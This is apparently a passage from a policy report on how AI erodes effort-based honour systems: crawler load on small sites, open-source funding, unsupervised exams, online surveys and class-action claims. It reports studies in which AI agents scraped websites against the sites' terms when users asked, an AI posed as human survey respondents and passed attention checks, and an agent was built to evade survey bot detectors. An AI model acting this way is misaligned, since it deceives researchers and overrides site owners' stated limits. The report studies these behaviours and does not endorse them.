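### Museums and small organisations

Many smaller organisations lack the engineers Wikimedia has to deal with crawlers. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* reports the results of a short survey sent in April 2025 to mailing lists for people who work with technology in galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Forty-three institutions replied, and 39 reported a recent increase in traffic, according to NISO's *Of AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025). 404 Media's *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums* reports that in the worst cases the crawlers overloaded the servers and human visitors couldn't see the collections at all. An institution whose website has just crashed is more likely to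 answer such a survey, so the share among all cultural institutions is probably lower than 39 in 43.

Open-source projects have had similar trouble. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) names SourceHut, which hosts code for many projects, and points out that suing AI companies isn't practical for such organisations.

Crawlers can burden a website even when each one requests pages slowly. If ten companies each send a crawler that requests a page every ten seconds, the site receives 86,400 requests a day. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, which publishes its data for anyone to use but had to start blocking crawlers automatically because they slowed its server for people. The paper estimates that its own blocking tool can often cut traffic by 90–95%. If that is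 roughly right, people account for a small share of the traffic to some free websites.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a text file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may read which pages. Crawlers are expected to check this file first and follow it, but nothing forces them to. To exclude a particular crawler, an owner has to know its name. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites barred GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, from every page. Only 6.5% barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, so some owners apparently object to the use of their pages for training but allow their use in answering questions.

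In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt file on a busy Duke University website every two weeks to test whether crawlers obey it. The strictest version barred nearly all crawlers from every page. The researchers measured what share of each crawler's requests complied with the ban.

| Crawler | Company | Purpose | Requests that respected a full ban |
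|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | 3% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | AI search | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | AI search | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | 4% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetching a page for one person | 100% |

Apple is the only company in the table that appears to have broken a promise to respect robots.txt, since ByteDance and Perplexity hadn't made one. Even that isn't certain, because any program can call itself Applebot, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some crawlers use false names. ChatGPT-User's perfect score is also odd, because when an earlier version of the file left one part of the site open, only 13% of its requests kept to that part.

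OpenAI's fetcher no longer seems to consult robots.txt. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI services about pages on their own test websites and watched which requests arrived. Anthropic's fetcher had nearly always read robots.txt within the hour before it requested a page. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers saw no request for it that they could attribute to xAI, the company behind Grok. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the results show which fetchers checked the rules but not whether they would have obeyed a ban.

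OpenAI says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each fetch. This argument is reasonable up to a point, since browsers don't check robots.txt either, and an assistant that opens one page for one person puts little load on the site. But Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the page and use it to answer other customers' questions, which makes the fetch look less like one person opening a page in a browser.

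A site can recognise and block OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User. xAI's fetcher is harder to recognise because it identifies itself as an ordinary browser and uses addresses on more than a thousand networks. It typically sends six requests for each question.

Chen and colleagues cite the internet company Cloudflare, which reported that fetches prompted by users' questions grew more than fifteenfold in 2025. The figure covers only Cloudflare's own network, and the company sells tools for controlling bots.

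Users can also tell an agent to copy a page from a site that forbids it. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents built on six models from around the start of 2026 would, on request, scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. Five of the six almost never declined, and Grok declined 11% of the time. When the request included the site's rules and a warning that breaking them might be illegal, Claude and Gemini declined about 86% of the time, but Qwen still went ahead in most cases.

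For 1,024 of these websites, the ban appeared only in the terms of service, a legal document for human readers, and not in robots.txt. Agents that gave a reason for going ahead usually said that robots.txt allowed it. Copying one front page does very little harm, and people didn't apply the rules very accurately either. Human participants who weren't reminded of the rules declined 49% of the time on sites that banned scraping and 39% on sites that didn't.

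### Software whose users never visit its authors

Open-source authors can lose customers even if no crawler overloads their website. Before using a free library, a package of ready-made code, a programmer used to read its website, which might advertise a paid version or the author's services. Now an AI agent may choose the library, install it and write the code that uses it, and the programmer may never learn the library's name.

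*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. In the model, developers put in the work of writing a project before they know how good it will be, then release it if the reward justifies the work of packaging and maintaining it. The reward, which can be money, reputation or a job offer, depends on how many people use the project directly. If a share v of use goes through AI, the reward per user falls to (1 − v) times what it was.

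AI also helps developers in the model. It makes existing software easier to use, and since developers build new software out of old, their costs fall. With the values that Koren and colleagues prefer and 70% of use going through AI, writing a project becomes about 12% cheaper. That would make up for an 11% fall in the reward per user, but the reward falls by 70%. The paper's formulas then give these changes:

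| Compared with no AI | Only developers use AI | 70% of all use goes through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Projects released | no change | −70% |
| Average quality of released projects | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

The best evidence for the model comes from Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using the toolkit. This fits the model's prediction that use can rise while rewards fall. But revenue fell twice as much as visits, so lost visits probably weren't the only cause. For example, chatbots can now produce ready-made page designs like the ones Tailwind sells.

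Koren and colleagues also cite a study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which found that ChatGPT reduced activity by about 25% within six months. This is good evidence that people ask each other fewer questions, but it doesn't show that maintainers lost anything, and some may be glad to have fewer beginners' questions to answer.

One objection is that AI makes software much cheaper to write and maintain. The model includes only part of this, the 12%. It holds fixed the cost of developers' labour and the cost of releasing and maintaining a project, and it bases its estimate of AI's benefits on experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26–56%. Today's agents can do far more. If AI cut both of those costs by 70%, the same proportion by which it cuts the reward, the model's equations imply that developers would release as many projects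 as before. The average project would be about 10% worse, but users would be about 35% better off because AI would make the software so much easier to use.

So a lot depends on whether maintenance really takes that much less work now. Vercel's experience with its own agents suggests it does, but curl's experience with AI-assisted security reports suggests the opposite. Those reports also conflict with the model's assumption that people who use software through AI give its authors nothing back, although the reports brought curl work rather than income.

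Many maintainers also don't depend on visitors, because an employer pays them to work on open source. Koren and colleagues calculate that if AI users brought in nothing, at least 84% of developers' reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on visitors for developers to keep starting as many projects as before. Employers, foundations and large customers pay for a lot of open-source work, but the researchers judge that in many areas this funding falls well short of that share. The people most exposed are probably those who, like Tailwind's creator, give away a popular product and live on what its visitors buy.

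### Puzzles at the door

Websites that can't rely on robots.txt have started to put obstacles in front of their pages. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can open a site. A person waits a moment, usually once, but a crawler that keeps arriving from new addresses has to keep solving puzzles, which uses computing time. (Computer scientists call this proof of work.)

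The puzzle runs in JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages. Chen and colleagues saw no sign that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI run such programs, so Anubis would probably stop all three. It might not stop a crawler that controls a real browser without a screen, since the browser can solve the puzzle. In Kim and colleagues' test, such crawlers respected the full ban in only 1% of their requests. Anubis may therefore turn away Anthropic's fetcher, which reads the rules, and let in crawlers that ignore them, as long as they do the computation.

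The puzzle can also turn away people who switch off JavaScript for security, archives whose crawlers don't run it, and blind readers who ask an assistant to fetch a page and describe its charts. The site's owner can exempt archives, but other crawlers may then claim to be archives. A museum whose website keeps crashing is still much better off with the puzzle, because nearly everyone can get past it and nobody can see the collection while the site is down. A site that can handle its traffic has much less reason to use one.

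### Charging for each visit

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, introduced "pay per crawl". It lets website owners set a price for crawlers and block those that don't pay. Owners could earn income from some of the crawler traffic this way, but only from crawlers that identify themselves.

Stored copies also limit what a publisher can earn by charging for each fetch. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI used its copy of a page for about half an hour before fetching the page again, and the other two companies often kept theirs for a day or more. At one cent per fetch, a publisher would earn at most about 48 cents a day from OpenAI for a page, whether fifty people asked about it or 50,000. Reuse does keep the load down, which matters more to a museum than to a newspaper. But a publisher who wants to be paid for readers would have to charge for each answer,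 and only the AI company knows how many answers it gave.

A price also keeps out people who didn't cause the problem. A graduate student who wants to compare ten thousand old web pages would owe $100 at a cent each, and an archive that copies billions of pages couldn't pay at all. Owners could let both in free, but they would need a way to recognise them, and some owners may never think to do it. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network already blocks AI agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly joined websites.

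### Licences that a program can read

A gentler approach is to state more clearly what automated visitors may do. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a line Cloudflare devised for robots.txt that lets a site's owner separately permit or refuse search, use in AI answers, and AI training. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a file that would also cover consent and payment.

These licences don't keep any human reader out, and Imperial and colleagues' results suggest that they could help. The agents in their study often checked robots.txt but overlooked the terms of service, so a ban in robots.txt should have a better chance of working. The licences still depend on goodwill, and Cloudflare's three categories don't mention archiving or research. Cloudflare has also said it will add the line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, so AI companies may reasonably wonder whether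 the site's owner chose it.

Websites would also have to let programs read the licence, because agents can't follow terms they can't read. About 30% of the sites in Imperial and colleagues' study had protection that stopped automated visitors from opening even the terms of service, so the researchers had to look up those terms by hand.

### Bulk copies and paid access

Offering the whole collection as one download is often the best way to reduce the load without shutting anyone out. Wikipedia has long done this for its text. A company that takes the download doesn't need to request millions of pages, and researchers and archives can use the same file. But many crawlers use the same method on every site and don't check for a download. A small museum may not have anyone to prepare one, and the file doesn't bring any readers back to the site.

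The Wikimedia Foundation also charges companies such as Google and Meta that use its articles heavily, and slows down certain scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, so these companies pay for fast and reliable delivery, not for permission. Everyone else can still read for free. This seems the fairest of the paid schemes, because it charges the companies that cause much of the cost. It works for Wikipedia because those companies need an up-to-date copy of its articles, and few museums could expect the same demand for their collections.

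For software, Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share their subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use each project, much as music services pay musicians. The companies can already see which libraries their agents load. If developers' reward depended entirely on use, each AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user for developers to keep starting as many projects as before. Payment by use would also tempt maintainers to inflate their share by having agents load their libraries repeatedly.

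A payment from Google can make up for donations that Wikipedia loses, but it can't replace the visitors who corrected errors such as wrong dates. AI assistants could report the mistakes that their users notice, and Wikipedia's volunteers would have to check those reports.

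## Honour systems: unsupervised exams, online surveys and settlement claims

Robots.txt is an honour system for machines, since it relies on crawlers to follow rules that nothing enforces. Human institutions that use honour systems take people at their word and rarely check. Some universities don't supervise exams, survey companies pay strangers for opinions they can't verify, and some legal settlements pay anyone who signs a statement that they bought a faulty product.

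Most people are honest in such arrangements partly because of conscience, partly because someone might notice, and partly because cheating is a bother. Someone who weighs all three cheats only if

b > c + q × F + g

where b is the gain from cheating, c is the effort, q is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and g is how bad cheating would make them feel.

AI most clearly lowers c. A student who wanted help with a mathematics exam used to need a friend who could solve the problems, and now needs only a phone. AI can also lower q, because a friend who helped would know about the cheating and might tell someone. Its effect on g is harder to judge. Some people may feel less guilty about asking a chatbot than about asking a friend, and many feel less guilty about anything they think everyone else is doing.

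### Princeton brings back supervision

Princeton has had an Honor Code for in-class exams since 1893. Students sign a pledge that they haven't cheated and must report anyone they suspect, and a committee of students investigates. In return, the faculty left them unsupervised. The system always relied on students reporting each other as well as on conscience. Under the faculty's rules, a student who took an exam away from classmates needed a proctor (a supervisor), because nobody else would be there to report cheating.

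In spring 2026 two deans proposed supervising every in-class exam. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) says that many students and professors had asked for the change because they thought cheating had become widespread. AI had made cheating easier, and small devices were hard for other students to spot. Many students reported cheating anonymously because they feared that classmates would shame them on social media, and the committee had trouble following up those reports.

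Princeton's faculty approved the proposal almost unanimously on 11 May (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*), and it took effect on 1 July. Students still sign the pledge, and proctors report what they see to the student committee but don't interfere during the exam.

AI was only part of the reason. Fear of social media is unrelated to chatbots, and Princeton University's *Report from the Honor System Review Committee* (2018) recommended more faculty involvement four years before ChatGPT. In remarks republished by AACRAO, an association of university registrars, Princeton sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele said that many students felt they could no longer enforce the code, and that AI was "the breaking point".

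In a student newspaper's 2025 survey of more than 500 seniors, nearly half knew of a violation but fewer than 1% had ever reported one, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Princeton Changes Its 133-Year-Old Honor Code Over AI Cheating Fears* (2026). Some may have heard only a rumour, and several may have had the same incident in mind. Even so, classmates who saw a student cheat were unlikely to report it.

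### What the committee's case numbers show

The Princeton University Honor Committee's *Aggregate Statistics, 2015-2019* (2020) lists 118 reports over five academic years, 38 of which went to a hearing. The committee found 24 students responsible, about five a year. Phones accounted for 20 of the reports and four of the findings. The usual penalty for using a phone was a year's suspension.

Later figures cover students who used notes, phones, AI or other outside material without permission. *What’s Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* (Cipriano, 2025) reports that the committee found seven students responsible from 2015 to 2020 and 14 from 2020 to 2025. A table in *Princeton Ends 133-Year-Old Tradition as Data Shows AI Cheating Cases Increase* gives 16 for the second period. It also shows 33 reports in each period, with hearings rising from 13 to 24.

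The number of findings doubled, but from a very low level, and the increase has several possible explanations. Professors had moved many take-home exams into the classroom, so the committee could catch someone at more exams. More than two of the five later years came before ChatGPT. The number of reports didn't change, so the reports may have contained better evidence, or the committee may have become stricter.

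More recent figures are higher. Shibu (2026), in *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*, cites a former chair of the committee who put its caseload at about 60 in one year. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) also describes an increase. But case numbers everywhere depend heavily on whether people are willing to report. At the University of Virginia, which introduced a range of penalties in July 2023, reports have risen in every committee term since then and reached 101 in 2025–26, according to The Cavalier Daily (2026). Students may be more willing to report a classmate when the committee can choose a milder penalty. The Williams Record reports that violations at Williams College were on course to more than quadruple in a year. The college had just let professors impose penalties without a hearing, and an official there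 thought the increase was mainly due to professors reporting more.

The small number of cases therefore doesn't show that cheating is rare. About 150 Princeton seniors, 30% of those who answered the 2025 survey, admitted to having cheated on an assignment or exam, whereas the student committee made only 24 findings in five years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the committee handles only in-class exams and much of the cheating was presumably on homework.

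### Does supervision destroy trust?

Princeton's student newspaper argued in 1876 that it was bad policy "to suspect a man of being a rogue" to make sure he was a scholar. Horowitch (2026) quotes the line in *How AI Killed a 133-Year-Old Princeton Tradition* and doubts that it still holds, but many students still agree with it. Bonette reports that 44.9% of the 806 respondents to a student government survey opposed proctors, while 50.1% favoured them. The opponents mostly said that students should behave honourably and that students and faculty should trust each other.

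A good reason to trust students is that those who could cheat but don't are practising honesty when nobody is looking, which most jobs will require. Supervised students get no credit for being honest, and some may start to treat the rules as the proctor's responsibility and cheat whenever the proctor isn't there. In *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), a guest article in The Daily Princetonian, Frank Strasburger argues that the kind of community students are willing to live in matters more than where or how they take exams.

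But Princeton's code also required students to report cheating, and hardly any did. When a professor relies on students to police each other and they don't, the honest ones have to compete with cheats. Several students told Cipriano that they felt they had to use AI against the rules or fall behind. Students are less likely to follow their conscience under that pressure, so supervision may help by assuring honest students that others aren't getting away with cheating.

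If supervision does weaken conscience, cheating on homework and essays should rise faster at Princeton than at similar universities that still leave exams unsupervised. There may soon be few such universities left to compare with Princeton. Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* says that instructors anywhere in the university may supervise in-person exams from September 2026.

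### A take-home exam at Brown

In March 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, set his first take-home midterm in his 34 years there. He did so because a gunman had attacked the campus in December, and some students were still too traumatised to sit in a classroom. Two students in his course had been among the wounded. Students could not use books or other help during the exam.

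Serrano made the exam harder than usual, but 40 of the 86 students got a perfect score. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports an average of 96, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years. One problem had a short, elegant proof, but dozens of students gave a convoluted one instead. ChatGPT produced the same convoluted argument when the graders gave it the question.

Serrano told the class what he had found and said the final would be in person. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) reports that 18 students then left the course and nine more skipped the final. The 59 who took it averaged about 48, compared with at least 65 in every earlier class, and 19 of them failed.

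The dropout pattern is at least as informative as the marks, because students with top marks normally have the least reason to leave. Of the 40 students with perfect scores, 22 dropped out (55%), compared with five of the other 46 (11%).

These figures can't show how many students cheated. Students usually do better with more time and less stress, and a final covers more material than a midterm. The in-person exam also took place on a campus where some students still found classrooms frightening. Serrano had never set a take-home midterm before, so nobody knows how many of his students would have cheated on one before AI, for example by opening the textbook. The shared proof is good evidence that many used ChatGPT, but it doesn't prove that any particular student did. The Decoder reports that administrators told Serrano to report each case individually. He called the response "meek", but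 a university that punished students because of class averages would punish some innocent ones.

Serrano has given up take-home exams for good and no longer counts homework towards the grade. Honest students also lose the chance to work on harder problems. Serrano used to value take-home exams because professors could set problems that needed three days of thought rather than three hours. At Princeton, the historian David Bell dropped his take-home midterm but kept the final research paper because he considers it too important to lose. He still relies on his students' honesty for that paper.

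### An AI that answers surveys

People who fill in online surveys usually do it for a small payment, at home, with nobody watching. Researchers rely on them to be who they say they are and to read the questions. Researchers also add checks, such as a question with an obvious right answer, to catch people who don't.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI system could pass as a human survey respondent. The system answered as an invented person with a given age, education, income and other traits. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Its answers were also consistent with one another. As an 88-year-old grandmother, for instance, it reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because hers had grown up. It could also be instructed to favour one side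 in a poll, and it could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

A small number of false answers can reverse a close poll. If 1,000 people split 51% to 49%, the leader is 20 people ahead, and 21 added false answers for the other side, about 2% of the new total, would change who leads. If the split is 60% to 40%, it takes 201, or about 17%. These figures assume that every false answer favours the same side. Someone who uses AI only to collect payments has no reason to favour one side, though their answers can still distort results.

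### How many answers come from AI

Westwood showed that an AI can complete a survey set up by the AI's own designer. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that getting into a real panel, the pool of people a survey company pays to answer, is much harder. An AI would have to keep up an account that looked like one real person across many surveys, while the company compared its behaviour with everyone else's. They also complain that Westwood hasn't released the code, so others can't repeat the test. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One co-author of the reply works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

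Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents among respondents on seven platforms. They first gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, and to several AI agents. Five of the tests flagged many agents and hardly any people. The researchers then counted how many respondents on the seven platforms failed at least one of those five tests.

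| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and the difference between Prolific and the people tested in person could be chance. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text. But the failure rate on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, is far too high to be chance, and it affected the survey's findings. Mechanical Turk respondents seemed much more accepting of using AI to answer surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues removed everyone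 who had failed a test.

A study funded by Prolific found much less, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* It included only people with a good record on their platform, which may explain part of the gap. The flagged answers were also poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers tested did better than people, so the flagged answers may have come from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood points out that Prolific profits from a reassuring result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detector. Still, both studies found a much smaller problem on most platforms than on Mechanical Turk.

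Most bad answers to online surveys may still come from people. Between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts that gave poor answers. When asked to name pictures of objects, such as an aubergine, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English word, although the surveys were meant for Americans. When the researchers invited suspected bots to video interviews, people appeared. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* also describes social media groups where people trade survey accounts. Money had weakened this honour system well before AI agents could answer a survey, but an AI that writes fluent English would make such respondents harder to recognise.

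Other respondents are who they say they are but let a chatbot help, so identity checks don't catch them. In a 2024 study that Westwood cites, 34% of people in a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer questions that asked for a written response. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with such a question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but researchers studying how people put things in their own words can't ignore it.

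Effort still protects surveys to some extent. Zhang and colleagues told an expert exactly how their five tests worked, and the expert built an agent that got past four of them, without trying to get past the fifth. The agent cost $6.23 to run and took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that paid $1 and took people about eight minutes. Nobody would run it for the money unless it became about six times cheaper. A campaign that wanted to change a poll wouldn't need to make a profit, however, and its bigger obstacle would probably be keeping up enough believable accounts rather than the running cost.

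### Settlements that pay on a signature

When a company settles a lawsuit brought on behalf of everyone who bought a product, few buyers still have a receipt. Many American settlements therefore pay people who sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that they bought it. Unlike students in an unsupervised exam, claimants have no classmates nearby who might notice a lie, and a prosecutor is very unlikely to pursue someone over $50. So apart from conscience, the main deterrent to false claims was the effort of finding the settlement and filling in the form.

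If the company pays a fixed sum that claimants share, false claims take money from honest claimants and cost the company nothing. Suppose 200,000 real buyers share $10 million and get $50 each. If 800,000 false claims come in, each claim pays $10, and $8 million goes to people who bought nothing.

The administrator could check every claim, but the cost would normally come out of the same fund. At $5 a claim, checking all one million would use up half of it. Even if the checks were perfect, the real buyers would get $25 each, which is more than the $10 they would get without checks but half of what they should have had. With only 10,000 false claims, checking would reduce their payment from about $48 to about $45.

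These numbers are illustrative and don't measure how common false claims are. AI may matter less here than in exams, because an ordinary program can easily fill in a form that asks for a name, an address and a signature, as one did when it filed 7.7 million net neutrality comments in 2017. Agents that search for settlements on someone's behalf are newer. An agent told to claim everything its user is owed might sign claims for products the user never bought, but it might also find money for buyers who had never heard of the settlement. If four million people bought the product and all of them claimed, each would get $2.50 even without any false claims.

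### What it costs to check in person

Supervising exams is cheap because the students are already in one room. Two proctors at $40 an hour for three hours cost $240, or less than $3 for each of the 86 students in a class the size of Serrano's. A course grade is worth far more than that to the student and to anyone who relies on it later.

A survey costs much more to supervise. Paying a research assistant $20 an hour to sit with each person during Zhang and colleagues' eight-minute survey would have added about $2.70 to a $1 payment, before the cost of bringing people in. Westwood thinks researchers may have to go back to older methods, such as surveying students or contacting people at randomly chosen addresses. But a panel company can verify someone's identity once and use the result for years. A $5 check spread over 100 surveys adds five cents to each, which may be why some panels do so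 much better than others.

Settlement administrators usually deal with each claimant only once. If a claimant spent two hours travelling to an identity check, worth $40 at $20 an hour, and the interview cost the fund $15, the check would cost $55 in total to protect a $50 payment. It also wouldn't prove the claim, because a real person with a valid passport can still lie about having bought a bottle of shampoo three years ago. Asking for receipts would stop more false claims, but if only one real buyer in ten had kept one, 180,000 of the 200,000 real buyers would get nothing. Checking a random sample of claims would cost much less.

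## Redesigns that replace lost effort

Checking everyone in person costs too much for most institutions, so they need cheaper ways to do what effort used to do. Shahidi and colleagues discuss several in *The Coasean Singularity?*, named after the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued in 1937 that firms and markets look the way they do partly because it takes work to find someone to trade with, agree on terms and make sure the other side keeps to them. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of this work at very little cost.

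Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents will often help consumers, for instance by matching people to phone contracts that suit how they use their phones. But agents can also cause congestion. If an agent sends a hundred more job applications, the applicant has a slightly better chance of a job, and a hundred employers each have one more application to read. When every applicant does this, all of them may end up worse off, although each has made a sensible choice. The textbook remedy is to charge people for the burden they place on others. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to introduce charges, limits and identity checks, but they don't test any of these.

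Which remedy suits an institution depends on what effort did there.

| What effort did | What could do it instead | When the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limited the number of submissions | Caps, with proof that each sender is a different person | Agents help everyone use their full allowance |
| Separated serious senders from the rest | Deposits, duties to review, tests that a program can run | Honest senders lack the money, or nobody can quickly tell who was right |
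| Made abuse unprofitable | Random audits with penalties, deposits | Honest people can't prove their case |
| Kept people from claiming what an institution had promised them | Nothing | The institution has to pay up or promise less |

### Refundable deposits

An institution could ask each sender for a deposit, D, and return it only if the submission succeeds. With p as the chance of success, b as the benefit and c as the submission cost, a person files when

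p × b − c > (1 − p) × D

The left side is what the sender would expect to gain without a deposit, and the right side is the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it.

The software company pays $500 for each genuine fault. Before the deposit is counted, an opportunist whose agent-written report costs $1.67 and has a 2% chance of being right expects to gain $8.33. The opportunist would lose the deposit 98% of the time, so a deposit above about $8.50 turns that gain into an expected loss. An expert who spends eight hours, worth $160, on a report with a 60% chance of being right expects to gain $140. The expert would lose the deposit only 40% of the time, so the report is still worth filing with a deposit of up to $350.

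A $40 deposit would cover the two hours the company spends checking a false report. With that deposit, an agent-written report is worth sending only if it has at least about an 8% chance of being right. A $233 deposit would raise that minimum to 32%, the same as when every report took eight hours to write.

The deposit works better than effort did in one way, because it selects for people who are likely to be right, whether or not they find reports easy to write. Someone with a 60% chance of being right who needed twenty hours to write a report in acceptable English would not have filed one before. With an agent and a $233 deposit, this person expects to gain about $205, and so files.

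However, many people can't afford to risk $233, even at good odds. Others misjudge the odds. Stenberg thinks many of the people who sent curl worthless reports sincerely believed in them, and someone who mistakes a 2% chance for a 50% one would pay the deposit, though probably only once or twice. A company that keeps lost deposits also has a reason to reject good reports, so it should give the money to someone else or let an outsider settle disputes. For complaints and benefit claims, where many people with good cases are poor, a deposit would do more harm than good.

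Deposits also stop working if AI makes everyone's reports good. The sender of an agent-written report with a 90% chance of being right would accept a deposit of almost $4,500. If a hundred such reports arrived with $233 deposits, the company would keep only $2,330, from the ten that were wrong, while checking them all would take 200 hours, worth $4,000. The shortage would then be of people to check reports and fix the problems they describe. A non-refundable fee would raise money to hire them, but it makes little sense for a project like curl, which no longer pays rewards and would be charging people for helping it.

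### Making the sender's computer work

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, the computer scientists Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email. One of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They wanted sending an email to require computing time instead of money, because they didn't want a note to a friend to cost as much as a postage stamp.

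The puzzle has to be fairly hard to solve and very easy to check, and solving many at once mustn't save any work. One of Dwork and Naor's examples asks for a number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by a large prime. With a small prime such as 23, the required remainder might be 2. It takes some searching to find 5, but anyone can check it with one multiplication. In the real scheme the prime has about 300 digits, and the puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse a solution. Dwork and Naor gave the example of a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Friends could exempt each other, and conference organisers could pay a fee to send announcements without solving thousands of puzzles.

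Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a spammer could run a computer for about $1 a day, including the machine, electricity and internet connection, and would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers a tenth of a cent per email, and enough advertisers sold high-margin goods for that price to return. At that price, a spammer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to keep the spammer below that number.

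Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles took slow computers four times as long. A puzzle that limited a fast machine to 2,000 emails a day would therefore limit an honest sender with a slow computer to only about 500. That is roughly eight times what an ordinary computer sent, which was about 60 a day, not counting mailing lists.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. If viruses gave them control of a million machines, keeping spam down to 1% of genuine email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, with almost six minutes of puzzle-solving per email. Laurie and Clayton checked one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that about 1.6% had exceeded this limit. If computers solved puzzles only during the hours when their owners were sending email, the limit would have affected 13% of customers.

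Puzzles suit bug reports and job applications even less, because each is worth much more than a spam email. If computing costs a dollar a day, a puzzle would have to keep a computer busy for more than eight days to wipe out the opportunist's $8.33. Someone reporting a real bug from one laptop would have to wait just as long. Anubis can use much easier puzzles because each web page is worth very little to a crawler's operator.

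### Six grant applications a year

A cap limits the number of submissions regardless of their merit. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced one after some researchers submitted unusually large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI. Some had submitted more than 40, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers. Since 25 September 2025, NIH has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, according to its *Apply Responsibly* (2025). It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed.

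Applications have still reached a record number. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports 33,640 for the round that ended in May 2026. By early September, before the deadlines for small businesses had passed, NIH had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027.

This doesn't show that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it, and other things also changed. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that a 43-day government shutdown left more than 32,000 applications waiting for review. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's blog post, says that the share of applications that won funding fell from about 20% to about 13% in 2025, and that many good proposals came back the next year. Researchers whose chances have fallen have a reason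 to apply more often, whether or not they use AI.

But the cap could not have reduced the total by much, since only 1.3% of applicants had sent more than six in 2024. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 13 send ten applications each and the others average one and a half. A limit of six removes 52 of about 1,610 applications, or 3%. If agents then helped everyone use their full allowance, NIH would receive 6,000. The cap does stop one person from sending 40, which may be all NIH wanted from it. To hold down the total, a limit has to be below what many people would otherwise send, like the two signals that economists get.

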